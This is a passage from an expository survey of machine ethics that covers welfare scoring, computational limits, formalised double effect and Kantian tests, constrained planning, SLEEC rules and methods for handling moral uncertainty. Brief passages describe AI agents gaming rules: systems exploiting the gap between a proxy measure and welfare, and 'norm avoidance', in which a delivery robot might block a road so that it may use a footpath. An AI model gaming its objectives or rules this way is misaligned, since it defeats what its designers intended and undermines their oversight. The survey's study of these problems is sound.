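Every score uses a measure that stands in for welfare, and a program that maximises the measure will exploit any gap between the two. Naser (2025), in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*, gives the example of recommender systems that maximise engagement and so promote addictive use. In the supplies example, a tin of infant formula might count as one unit at a site with no infants. The traffic planner's designers chose to leave a gap when they declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury and based harm on the chance of serious injury. Two collisions with the same chance of serious injury can therefore get the same score even if one is far more likely to kill.

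The score leaves out consequences beyond the horizon. Suppose everyone who gets fewer than two units falls ill the following month and loses four units as a result. Under option A, the 55 people at sites 2 and 3 then lose another 220 units in total, which lowers A's score to 240, below both B and C. A program that counts consequences only to the end of the week still picks A, as does one that looks a month ahead but discounts the later loss by about half.

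Considering a longer period takes in more consequences, but predictions about them become less reliable. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues. With little time and computing power, the robot predicts that the blockade will continue and saves the insulin. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. The robot could reliably predict the patient's death but not what would happen to the diabetics, and a plain sum of expected lives ignores that difference. Szabo and Modgil suggest giving the utilitarian verdict less weight when predictions are this unreliable. A utilitarian could reply that the robot should have used more cautious probabilities, though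 it may not have had time to work those out either.

Adding up welfare also requires comparing it between people. Suppose people at site 1 are already well stocked, so a unit does them only a third as much good as it does the others. The totals become 190, 220 and 210, and the lowest gains become 1, 1.33 and 1, so option B now has both the highest total and the highest minimum. B still wins under Nash welfare, because dividing one person's gains by three subtracts ln 3 from every option's score and doesn't change the ranking. Nash welfare is therefore attractive when nobody can say how one person's gain compares with another's, but it also ignores differences in need that a relief agency may know about and want to use.

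Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by measuring something physical. The traffic planner compares chances of injury rather than how much each person would mind being injured. Most people would probably accept this for a public road, but it would be less suitable for a care robot, whose users may differ greatly in what they find distressing.

### The cost of exact calculation

The supplies example takes a few hundred additions, but real decisions can be far harder because actions combine. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) begins with an agent that can learn the value of any action's outcome in one step. If the agent has to choose one of *n* actions, the work grows in proportion to *n*. If it can perform several actions, and their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects, it has to examine all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. If the order also matters,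 the number of possibilities grows faster than 2ⁿ.

| Available actions | Combinations | Ordered plans |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion plans a second, checking the last figure would take about 210 years.

Real agents also have to predict the outcomes. A standard tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, with a probability for each link. Exact calculation on an arbitrary network is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Approximating the answer is also NP-hard in general. When an agent sees only part of its surroundings and plans over an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, which means no algorithm can do it for every case, however long it runs. Stenseke concludes that a perfect moral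 machine is impossible, and that designers should aim for the best decision their resources allow.

It is less clear whether outcome-based theories are harder to compute than their rivals. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that consequentialism and deontology belong to equivalent complexity classes, with hedonism easier than either. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extended ethical judgment from single actions to whole plans and found a large difference. As Stenseke reports their results, checking a plan against two duty-based principles takes time proportional to its length, while the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete, which is probably even harder than NP. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each depends on how the researchers formalised the theories. For example, a rule against touching a certain switch takes little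 computation to check, but a rule against causing harm requires the same predictions as utilitarianism.

These results also describe the worst case. Stenseke acknowledges that small problems remain manageable, and that many hard problems become easy when they have a helpful structure. In a network where each event depends only on the one before, exact calculation is fast. Similarly, an agency handing out identical packs does not need to list every possible division if each further pack does a given person less good than the last and nobody's benefit depends on what others receive. It can reach the highest total by giving each pack in turn to whoever would gain most from it. But a designer may wrongly assume such a structure because it is convenient.

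Another reply is to look only a short way ahead and keep revising the plan. The traffic planner does this, and so does a small humanoid robot described in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020). Vanderelst and Winfield gave this robot a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings every few seconds. The engine assigns negative utility to predicted violations of Asimov's laws, with the most negative values for harm to humans, and interrupts any plan that would lead to a violation. Nallur warns that a mistake in coding these values could reverse the robot's priorities. Frequent revision works well for preventing collisions, which a simulation can predict seconds in advance, but not for preventing harms that build up slowly.

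Approximate search also saves time. The traffic planner compares only the paths it has generated, so it may overlook a safer one between them. Some approximate methods guarantee a result within a known distance of the best, but someone has to decide what distance is acceptable. Stenseke describes a dilemma in which the best solution is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. If the units are lives, an engineer should not decide alone whether that gap is acceptable.

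Utilitarians also reply, more philosophically, that their theory defines what makes an action right, not how to decide what to do. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all understood it this way. A designer could then do the demanding calculations in advance, find the rules that generally lead to good outcomes, and have the machine follow them. This approach, rule utilitarianism, saves time when time matters most, but like laws, the rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw.

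## Turning duties and prohibitions into rules

A rule utilitarian can drop a rule that stops working, but a duty holds regardless of the results. A program that applies duties needs information that a welfare sum leaves out, because two acts with the same results may differ in what the agent intended and how it acted.

### Acts, causes and intentions

Olson (2026) points out in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that a ban on causing harm forbids a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient unless someone writes in an exception for surgery. A murderer might make the same cut. To tell the two apart, a program needs a description of the act, a causal model of what brings about what, and a record of the effects the agent is aiming at.

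*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes one way to store all this. HERA is a software library for judging acts by several ethical principles. The user lists the possible acts, their consequences, how good or bad each one is, and what the agent intends. The user also writes an equation for each consequence. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch, diverting it to a side track where it will kill one. The equations make "the one dies" true if the bystander throws the switch, and "the five die" true if not.

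The program works out causes from these equations. One event is a *but-for cause* of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To test this, the program sets the first event to false, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether the second event is still true. It can then sort the effects of an act. The goals are the effects on the list of intentions, the means are the events that the goals depend on, and the rest are side effects.

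### Double effect on the trolley tracks

The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about acts that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turn it into a checklist. An act passes if:

- it does not belong to a forbidden type
- its net benefit exceeds a set threshold
- the agent intends a good effect and no bad one
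- no bad effect is a means to a good one
- the agent would rather not have been in a situation that called for the act

They left the last condition out of their program because it requires difficult reasoning about situations that did not occur. They then ran the rest on two cases in which a trolley is heading for two people. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill a third person. In a version of the footbridge case, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which stops it. Each death counts as −1, and the threshold is 0.5.

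Throwing the switch and pushing a person each save two people and kill one, and both acts pass the first three conditions. They differ only in whether the death is a means of saving the two. To check this, the program deletes every statement that mentions the person who dies and works out again what will happen. Throwing the switch still saves the two if nobody is on the side track, but the trolley hits them if there is nobody to push. The program therefore permits the switch and rejects the push. Checking the means condition takes less than half a second in either case.

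Many people draw this distinction, and the program can output its reason for drawing it. But the deletion test is crude. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that it becomes less intuitive when both effects involve the same object. For example, the test would count a patient's scar as a means to the patient's recovery, since there is no recovery without the patient.

HERA removes the bad effect instead of the person, which creates other problems. Lindner and colleagues tried it on the switch case, which it permits, and on two others. In one, a care robot falsely tells an unmotivated old man that it will go to the junkyard if he does not exercise. HERA's utilitarian principle permits the lie because his health improves, but double effect forbids it because his false belief is what gets him to exercise. In the other, an overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the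 crew throws the biggest one into the sea. Double effect permits this. Most people would say that the crew killed the man, but he would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death.

They did not run the footbridge case, and the verdict would depend on how the modeller wrote the equations. Suppose that in the model, the impact of the man's body stops the trolley and also kills him. The trolley would still have stopped if he had survived, so his death is a side effect and HERA permits the push. To get the usual verdict that the push is wrong, the modeller has to score the impact itself as bad. The modeller therefore makes much of the moral judgment while building the causal model, before the program applies any principle.

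Intentions are also hard to check. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Under double effect, only the other car's action is permissible, although an observer would see no difference. The checker can't infer the intention from the car's utilities either, since an agent may value something highly but not pursue it because success is unlikely. A planning program with an explicit goal is easy to check, but if only a system's inputs and outputs are visible, the checker would have to ask it what it intends and rely on an honest answer.

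### Two tests from Kant

Kant's ban on treating people merely as means seems well suited to the same methods. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) encodes the ban and adds it to HERA. An act treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none harms them. The act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

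Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "means" in Kant's formula. On the narrow reading, an act uses a person as a means if something that affects the person helps bring about the goal. Pulling the switch in the trolley case passes, because the death on the side track saves nobody. On the wide reading, an act uses everyone its direct consequences affect. Pulling the switch then fails, because the bystander has no goal that benefits the person on the side track. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to the modeller, so the formula can permit or forbid pulling the switch.

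The test can also forbid acts that hurt nobody. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Everyone gains, but Bob is using Alice, so the program rejects the gift. If the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the gift passes. This fits Kant's concern with motives, but it leaves a loophole for machines, because a designer could make many acts permissible by adding goals without changing what the machine does.

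A ban on using people also does not cover ignoring them. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks past, he has not used her. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second principle, which requires the agent to choose, from the permissible acts, one whose goals benefit the most people. They could not capture Kant's duty to develop one's talents, because laziness and hard work can both have goals that benefit the agent. The but-for test also fails here, as it does in the boat case. If someone shoots a man who is about to die of poison, the shot does not count as a cause of his death.

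Kant's universal-law test applies to the agent's *maxim*, the principle on which the agent acts. In Singh (2022), *Automated Kantian Ethics*, a maxim consists of a circumstance, an act and a goal, as in "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of the test, in which a maxim fails if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone adopted it. The example fails because lenders would stop lending if everyone in need of cash made false promises.

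In symbols, a maxim *M* consists of circumstances *C*, an act *A* and a goal *G*. It is effective for a person if *G* comes about exactly when that person follows *M*. The added axiom is:

if *M* is not effective when everyone follows it, then *M* is prohibited.

Singh added this axiom to an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs. The axiom produced contradictions unless it excluded maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

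The system can distinguish lies from jokes. It assumes that nobody will believe a statement that everyone makes falsely. Universal lying therefore defeats the purpose of a lie, which needs someone to believe it, while a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. The system also permits lying to the murderer at the door, which Kant did not. The proof follows Korsgaard in assuming that the murderer conceals his plan, so the maxim is one of lying to a liar. It does not cover a murderer who announces his plan.

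Singh wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kantian philosophy. One requires that obligations never contradict each other. Singh's system passes all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the logic without the new axiom passes none. Singh developed the system against these tests, so passing them shows that it matches one reading of Kant, but not that it would decide well in new cases.

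The test's weak point is the choice of maxim. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money" passes, because lenders would still trust everyone else. To prevent this, Olson removes circumstances from maxims, leaving only an act and a purpose. The program then assumes that everyone with the purpose performs the act, assumes that the agent does too, and checks for a contradiction. For example, if Karli makes a false promise to get travel money, she must assume both that such promises bring in money and that they do not when everyone with her purpose makes them.

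This removes John Doe's excuse, but it also removes circumstances that do matter. The proof also relies on facts about the world, including the assumption that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever breaks one. That assumption is too strong, since people still trust such promises despite a good deal of cheating. Olson plans to replace "nobody" with notions such as "few" and "most". It also remains possible to redescribe the act. "Murdering a rival" fails the test, but "destroying a collection of cells", a true description of the same act, may pass.

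Neither program writes its own maxims. Singh gives the example of a military drone that could bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Someone has to decide whether to mention the hospital in the maxim, and that decision may determine the verdict.

### A duty as a limit on planning

If the designer already knows what to forbid, a machine can do without the philosophical test. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) keep the machine's task apart from its ethics. The task is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities and earns a reward. A policy π states what to do in each state, and *V*(π) is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The machine has to

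maximise *V*(π) subject to ρ(π),

where ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies the moral rule.

To solve this, a program works with μ(*s*, *a*), the expected (discounted) number of times that the machine takes action *a* in state *s*. A ban on certain states sets μ(*s*, *a*) to zero for every action with any chance of leading to one. A softer rule gives each neglected duty a penalty and limits the expected total:

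Σ μ(*s*, *a*) *k*(*s*, *a*) ≤ τ,

where *k*(*s*, *a*) is the expected penalty from taking action *a* in state *s*, and τ is the tolerance. Both rules are linear in μ, so ordinary optimisation software can find the best policy for a whole journey. A simpler safeguard, which vetoes one action at a time, cannot plan a route around a later problem.

Svegliato and colleagues tested this on a simulated car whose reward depended on travel time. The table shows how much value the car lost under each rule on three trips, as a percentage of the value an unrestricted car achieved.

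| Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Also stay below it among many pedestrians | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Neglect duties up to a tolerance of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Neglect duties up to a tolerance of 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Neglect duties up to a tolerance of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Drive only as a cautious driver would | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
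| Also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The unrestricted car drives ten miles an hour over the limit, so the top row shows only the loss from obeying the law. Copying a cautious driver, which the researchers present as a form of virtue ethics, causes exactly the same loss as the two bans together. The last row shows that a sensible-sounding rule can cause a large loss when the route to the destination passes through places the rule excludes.

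A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward. Seven experts in planning and robotics tried both methods on the same requirements. With the separate rule, they took 24 minutes on average, and everyone produced the fastest policy that met the requirements. When they edited the reward, they took 45 minutes, and most of their policies either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. The sample is small, but the supplies example suggests why they struggled to edit the reward.

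Once the floor of two units per person removes option A, the program picks B, and total welfare falls from 460 to 340, or about 26%. A penalty for each of the 55 people below the floor would give the same result only if it exceeded 120/55, or about 2.2 units. If A gave each person at site 1 twenty units instead of nine, the penalty would have to exceed 11. The floor excludes A in both cases, so the designer doesn't have to foresee the second.

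### When rules conflict or leave nothing

If the floor rises to three, only C remains, with a loss of 35%. If it rises to four, no option remains. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developer to reconsider the rule or the task. That is good advice during design, but it doesn't help a relief agency that has already loaded a truck and must decide where to send it.

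The usual remedy is to rank the rules and satisfy the most important one as far as possible, then the next, and so on, as the traffic planner does with its four levels of validity. But "as far as possible" has several meanings. It could mean leaving the fewest people below four units, which favors option B, with 30 people against 55 for A and 100 for C. It could also mean minimizing the largest individual shortfall, which favors C because nobody is more than one unit short. A strict ordering also lets a trivial improvement under a higher rule outweigh any loss under a lower one. Weighing duties against each other avoids this, but requires the designer to put numbers on their importance.

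Designers also tend to write prohibitions and forget commitments. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulate a rescue vehicle whose user has told it to save a victim called John. On the way, it comes across Sheila. A purely utilitarian agent drives through hazardous ground to reach her, misses John's deadline, and John dies. With an added rule against entering hazards, the agent takes a safer road to Sheila but still fails to save John.

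One reason is that the agent calculates utility only up to the moment it picks up Sheila. It gains 50 points for carrying her and does not count John's death if that comes later. A longer forecast might correct this mistake, but Muñoz-Avila and colleagues instead add a rule that permits a detour only if the agent can still complete its assigned rescue. This "dutiful" agent saves John first and then picks up a third victim, Max. In their experiments, it completed a high share of its assigned rescues while also helping others.

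### Exceptions and vague terms

Some conflicts disappear once the rules have exceptions. Such rules are called defeasible. For example, a taxi must not speed unless a passenger is having a heart attack, and that exception might itself not apply near a school. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, represents the reasons for and against applying a rule as arguments that attack one another. The rule applies if it survives the attacks relevant to the situation. Software advisors determine whether it applies and report violations to a learning agent, which adjusts its behaviour. Because exceptions are laborious to write by hand, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

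An agent can exploit exceptions to a rule. Alcaraz uses the term *norm avoidance* for cases where an agent games the norms instead of complying in the way their designer expected. For example, a delivery robot that may use a footpath only when the road is blocked might learn to block the road. A designer therefore has to check who created the exceptional circumstances, which again raises the questions about causes and intentions.

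SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) is the most developed method for writing rules with exceptions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes the whole process. A team collects norms from sources such as human-rights instruments and professional codes, translates them into concrete requirements, and validates those requirements. The team then builds them into the agent and verifies the agent before anyone uses it. Scallan reports that Radu Calinescu of the University of York presented the framework at the Manchester tutorial in November 2026.

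A SLEEC rule specifies a trigger, a response and any exceptions. For a care robot, "respect the user's privacy" might become a rule that when a visitor arrives, the robot lets them in within one minute, unless the user is undressed, in which case it asks the visitor to wait. The exceptions, or hedge clauses, determine which principle takes priority in a given context. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) stresses that the rules cover responses to particular conditions, not the system's overall goals, and proposes enforcing them while the system runs.

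*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives these rules a precise logical form so that standard software can reason with them. The software can search for situations in which two rules require incompatible responses, and the team can add a hedge clause before the robot encounters one. The software cannot check whether the team chose the right rules. People make that ethical judgment when they draw up the list, and the system as a whole still needs an ethical review.

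Some terms are harder to treat this way. The robot can detect whether someone is undressed, at least in principle, but distress comes in degrees. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose handling SLEEC rules with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. "The user is distressed" might have a value of 0.7, and the robot could respond more strongly as the value rises. This avoids an arbitrary jump between calm and distressed. The designer still has to decide how much distress counts as 0.7, and the robot still needs a cutoff for yes-or-no actions such as calling a nurse.

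### How likely is too likely?

A prohibition is clear when the agent knows what will happen. The strict ban in the driving tests forbids every action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state. This works for speeding, because the car controls its own speed. But a strict ban on killing pedestrians would forbid driving, since every real journey carries some risk of killing one.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the road to site 3 will be closed and its supplies will not arrive. The agency could state its floor of two units in three ways:

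- If everyone must be certain of two units, no option passes.
- If everyone must have at least a 95% chance of two units, B and C pass, and B has the higher expected total.
- If everyone must receive at least two units on average, only C passes, because B gives people at site 3 an average of 1.98.

A limit on probability also has to specify a period. A machine with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a violation in each decision has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 10,000 independent decisions. The same limit applied to a whole journey or year would be much stricter.

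Limiting the expected penalty, as in the softer driving rule, takes account of how serious a violation is as well as how likely. It also permits some violations, and a machine designed to save time will commit them. On one trip with a tolerance of 9, the simulated car drove carefully except on the first road, where it chose its speed partly at random and so sometimes drove faster than its duty of care allowed. This was the best policy under the rule, but few people would think it acceptable to neglect a duty of care at random.

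Uncertainty about values raises the same problem. HERA can use several moral models at once to calculate the probability that an act is permissible. In one deliberately absurd example, a robot does not know whether people value cakes or deaths. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, it assigns an 80% probability to baking being permissible under the utilitarian principle and a 20% probability to killing three people being permissible. A 20% probability is too low to justify killing, though it might be enough to justify a harmless act.

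*Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) takes a more practical approach, using reinforcement learning to train a car to reduce risk, with extra weight on rare, dangerous events. On real traffic data, this lowered ethical risk compared with other methods. Someone still has to decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. The natural answer is to allow less risk for worse harms. The rule then depends on both probability and severity, much like the risk score in the traffic planner. The main remaining difference from the outcome-based theory is that the duty forbids any risk above the limit, however large the benefit.

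## Combining several duties or several theories

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people have several duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one outweighs it. He called these *prima facie* duties. For example, a promise to meet a friend creates a duty to turn up, but the duty to help an injured stranger on the way may be stronger.

After giving up on their utilitarian program, Jeremy, Anderson and colleagues turned to Ross. They list his seven duties as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good, which fits the common view that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Ross left other conflicts between duties to intuition. A program has no intuition, and Anderson and colleagues worried that people could use theirs to excuse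 whatever they already wanted to do. The researchers therefore tried to extract a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

### Learning a principle from cases

The program MedEthEx advises on a single dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and a healthcare worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, and says which action is right. The program then subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's.

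| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Antibiotic for a deadly infection, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he denies having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
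| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program learns from these differences by inductive logic programming, a method that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. The four rows are the positive examples, and swapping the two actions in each row gives four negative ones. The program looks for a set of clauses, each stating a minimum difference for every duty. Every positive example must satisfy at least one clause, and no negative example may satisfy any. Under one of the four clauses it found, an action is preferable if it is at least three points better on autonomy, whatever the other differences are.

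The learned principle is to try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or sacrifice a large benefit. The dilemma has 18 possible cases, and these four were enough to produce a principle that also covered the other 14. The right answers came from the project's own ethicist and two published bioethicists, so this tests whether the program can compress their judgments, not whether the judgments are correct.

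A simpler program would give each duty a weight and add up the weighted scores, but no sensible weights fit even two of these cases. Let *h*, *g* and *a* be the weights on avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires *h* + *g* > *a*, and the antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *g*). Together they imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if *a* is positive. The clauses avoid this problem because they can make a fully autonomous refusal decisive.

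*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other dilemmas. GenEth starts with no list of duties and builds one as the ethicist enters cases. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a morally relevant feature or use a finer scale. In one set of cases, a car should take control from its driver if the driver is weaving between lanes for no reason, but not if the driver is speeding to a hospital. From six such cases, GenEth learned a principle with five clauses.

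To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with it every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, which is still high, but the questions came from dilemmas on which the researchers expected ethicists to agree. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree.

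The published driving principle can also contradict itself. Under one clause, any action that keeps the car in its lane better is preferable, with no further conditions. Under another, the same is true of any action that better prevents injury. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control is preferable under the lane clause, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under the injury clause. None of the six cases contained this conflict, so the learning process did not have to resolve it. An ethicist who thought of such a case could fix the principle by adding it.

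### Uncertainty between whole theories

Learning from agreed cases does not help a designer who cannot decide between total welfare, maximin and Nash welfare, because people who hold these theories disagree about the cases. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord ask in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) what someone should do when unsure which moral theory is right. Their framework mainly uses *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a theory, between 0 and 1, and *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a theory.

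Some theories only rank options, while others also measure how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics only ranks options. It treats murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but asking which of the two gaps is larger may make no sense.

In the supplies example, suppose the designer has a credence of 0.45 in total welfare, 0.30 in maximin and 0.25 in Nash welfare. The table compares the three options under several methods.

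| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Credence in the theory that ranks the option first | **0.45** | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Credence-weighted Borda score | 0.90 | **1.25** | 0.85 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, raw scores | **232** | 183 | 163 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, scores rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.45 | **0.51** | 0.44 |

**Following the most credible theory.** This is the easiest method, and it picks A. It ignores that A comes last on both of the other theories, in which the designer has a combined credence of 0.55. Its result also depends on how one counts theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of someone who has 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally between ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then the most credible single theory, so under this method the person should act selfishly despite being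 90% sure that egoism is wrong.

**Maximising expected choiceworthiness.** This method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. If *C*ₜ is the credence in theory *t* and *W*ₜ(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* on that theory, the program picks the option with the highest value of

Σₜ *C*ₜ *W*ₜ(*a*).

MacAskill and colleagues recommend this whenever the theories measure choiceworthiness on a common scale. The two versions in the table disagree because total welfare, maximin and Nash welfare do not share such a scale.

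**Voting by Borda count.** When theories only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues would treat each theory as a voter, with its credence as its number of votes. Option B gets 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 points and wins because no theory ranks it last. B is also the Condorcet winner, but MacAskill and colleagues reject rules that always elect one, because under any such rule, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to an outcome that is worse by that theory. The Borda count avoids this problem but ignores how much better one option is than another. On total welfare, A beats B by 120 units and B beats C by only 40, yet each gap is worth one point.

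Bostrom (2009) offered the **moral parliament** as a kind of metaphor, and Newberry and Ord develop it into a procedure. Each theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the credence placed in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote. This belief gives even a majority a reason to bargain with minorities. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so a very unpopular option cannot win by luck.

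Newberry and Ord expect such a parliament to find compromises, but in the supplies example it would not settle on B. Suppose each of 100 delegates wants the highest expected score on their own theory. If they all vote for their first choice, the lottery they believe will decide the outcome has an expected total of 382 units. Option B provides only 340, so the 45 delegates for total welfare have no reason to switch to it. No other exchange of votes between the three options would benefit everyone taking part. A therefore wins with 45 votes, against 30 for C and 25 for B.

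The delegates may also propose new options. If the agency can divide the supplies more finely, the delegates could propose a mixture of A and C that provides 6.3 units to each person at site 1 and 1.9 to everyone else. This mixture is better than the lottery under all three theories, with a total of 388 rather than 382, a minimum of 1.9 rather than 1.85 and a sum of logarithms of 118.1 rather than 106.9, so every delegate would have a reason to vote for it. A parliament is therefore more useful while the agency is still designing its options than when it has a fixed list.

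Newberry and Ord acknowledge other problems. Like ordinary majorities, the parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If it makes decisions one at a time, it may end up with a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. If it considers a lifetime of decisions together, the bargaining becomes too complex to work out. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses the mathematical theory of bargaining to study the parliamentary idea.

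### The problem of a common scale

Option A wins on raw scores because the options differ most on total welfare, by up to 160 points, compared with 19 on Nash welfare and 2 on maximin. If the designer recorded average welfare instead of total welfare, the theory would still rank the options the same way, since there are always 100 people, but its scores would be 100 times smaller. The expected scores would then be 27, 32 and 30, and B would win. A method whose answer depends on such a choice of units is hard to defend.

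One way to find a common scale is to look for a judgment that two theories share. MacAskill and colleagues show that this fails for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, because the exchange rate between the theories changes with the case used to set it. Suppose a prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length in years. On both theories, saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. If a drug gives each of two 16-year-olds nine more years, saving the second person is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If the two people are 64, saving the second is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

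Another response is to stop looking for the true scale and give every theory an equal say. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad, which is the 0-to-1 rescaling in the table. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to rescale the theories so that their scores all have the same variance, a method they call variance voting. B wins under both methods.

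However, rescaling has a serious weakness, because its result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the agency adds a split D that gives everyone one unit. All three theories rank D below both B and C, so adding it should not change the choice. Yet the rescaled expected scores for A, B and C become 0.66, 0.70 and 0.78, and C now wins. D stretches the scales for total welfare and Nash welfare, which shrinks the differences between A, B and C under those theories. The maximin scale stays the same because A already left some people with only one unit. Variance voting also switches to C. The designer can remove D before scoring, since every theory prefers B to it, but a bad option that just one theory favours is harder to exclude. The Borda count still picks B here, although MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that it too can depend on how one divides up the options.

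### Fanatical theories and doubtful credences

Even with a common scale, a theory with very little credence can dominate the decision if the stakes are enormous under that theory. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Suppose the designer has 1% credence in a theory on which unequal shares are as bad as losing a million units of welfare. The expected loss from A or B is then 10,000 units, so C wins unless the other theories favor A or B by more than that in expectation.

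Taking precautions against a 1% chance of disaster is reasonable when there is independent evidence about the size of the disaster, but here the stakes are large only according to the theory itself. Rescaling prevents fanaticism, since a theory with 1% credence can then add at most 0.01 to an option's score. However, it also gives a theory on which the decision hardly matters as much influence as one on which lives depend on it. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead about factual uncertainty, which suggests that every approach is reckless about tiny probabilities of huge stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices.

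It is also unclear where the credences should come from. MacAskill and colleagues explain how to act on them but mostly leave open what they should be. A designer could use personal judgment or survey the people affected, though a survey brings back the questions of who counts and how to ask them. Small changes in the credences can change the result. If the credence in total welfare rises from 0.45 to 0.50 and the other two shrink in proportion, the rescaled scores favour A by 0.50 to 0.49. Nobody can measure a belief in a moral theory that precisely. The Borda count keeps picking B until the credence in total welfare reaches about 0.59. A designer should therefore report the range of credences over which an answer holds. If the answer changes within the plausible range, a person should decide.

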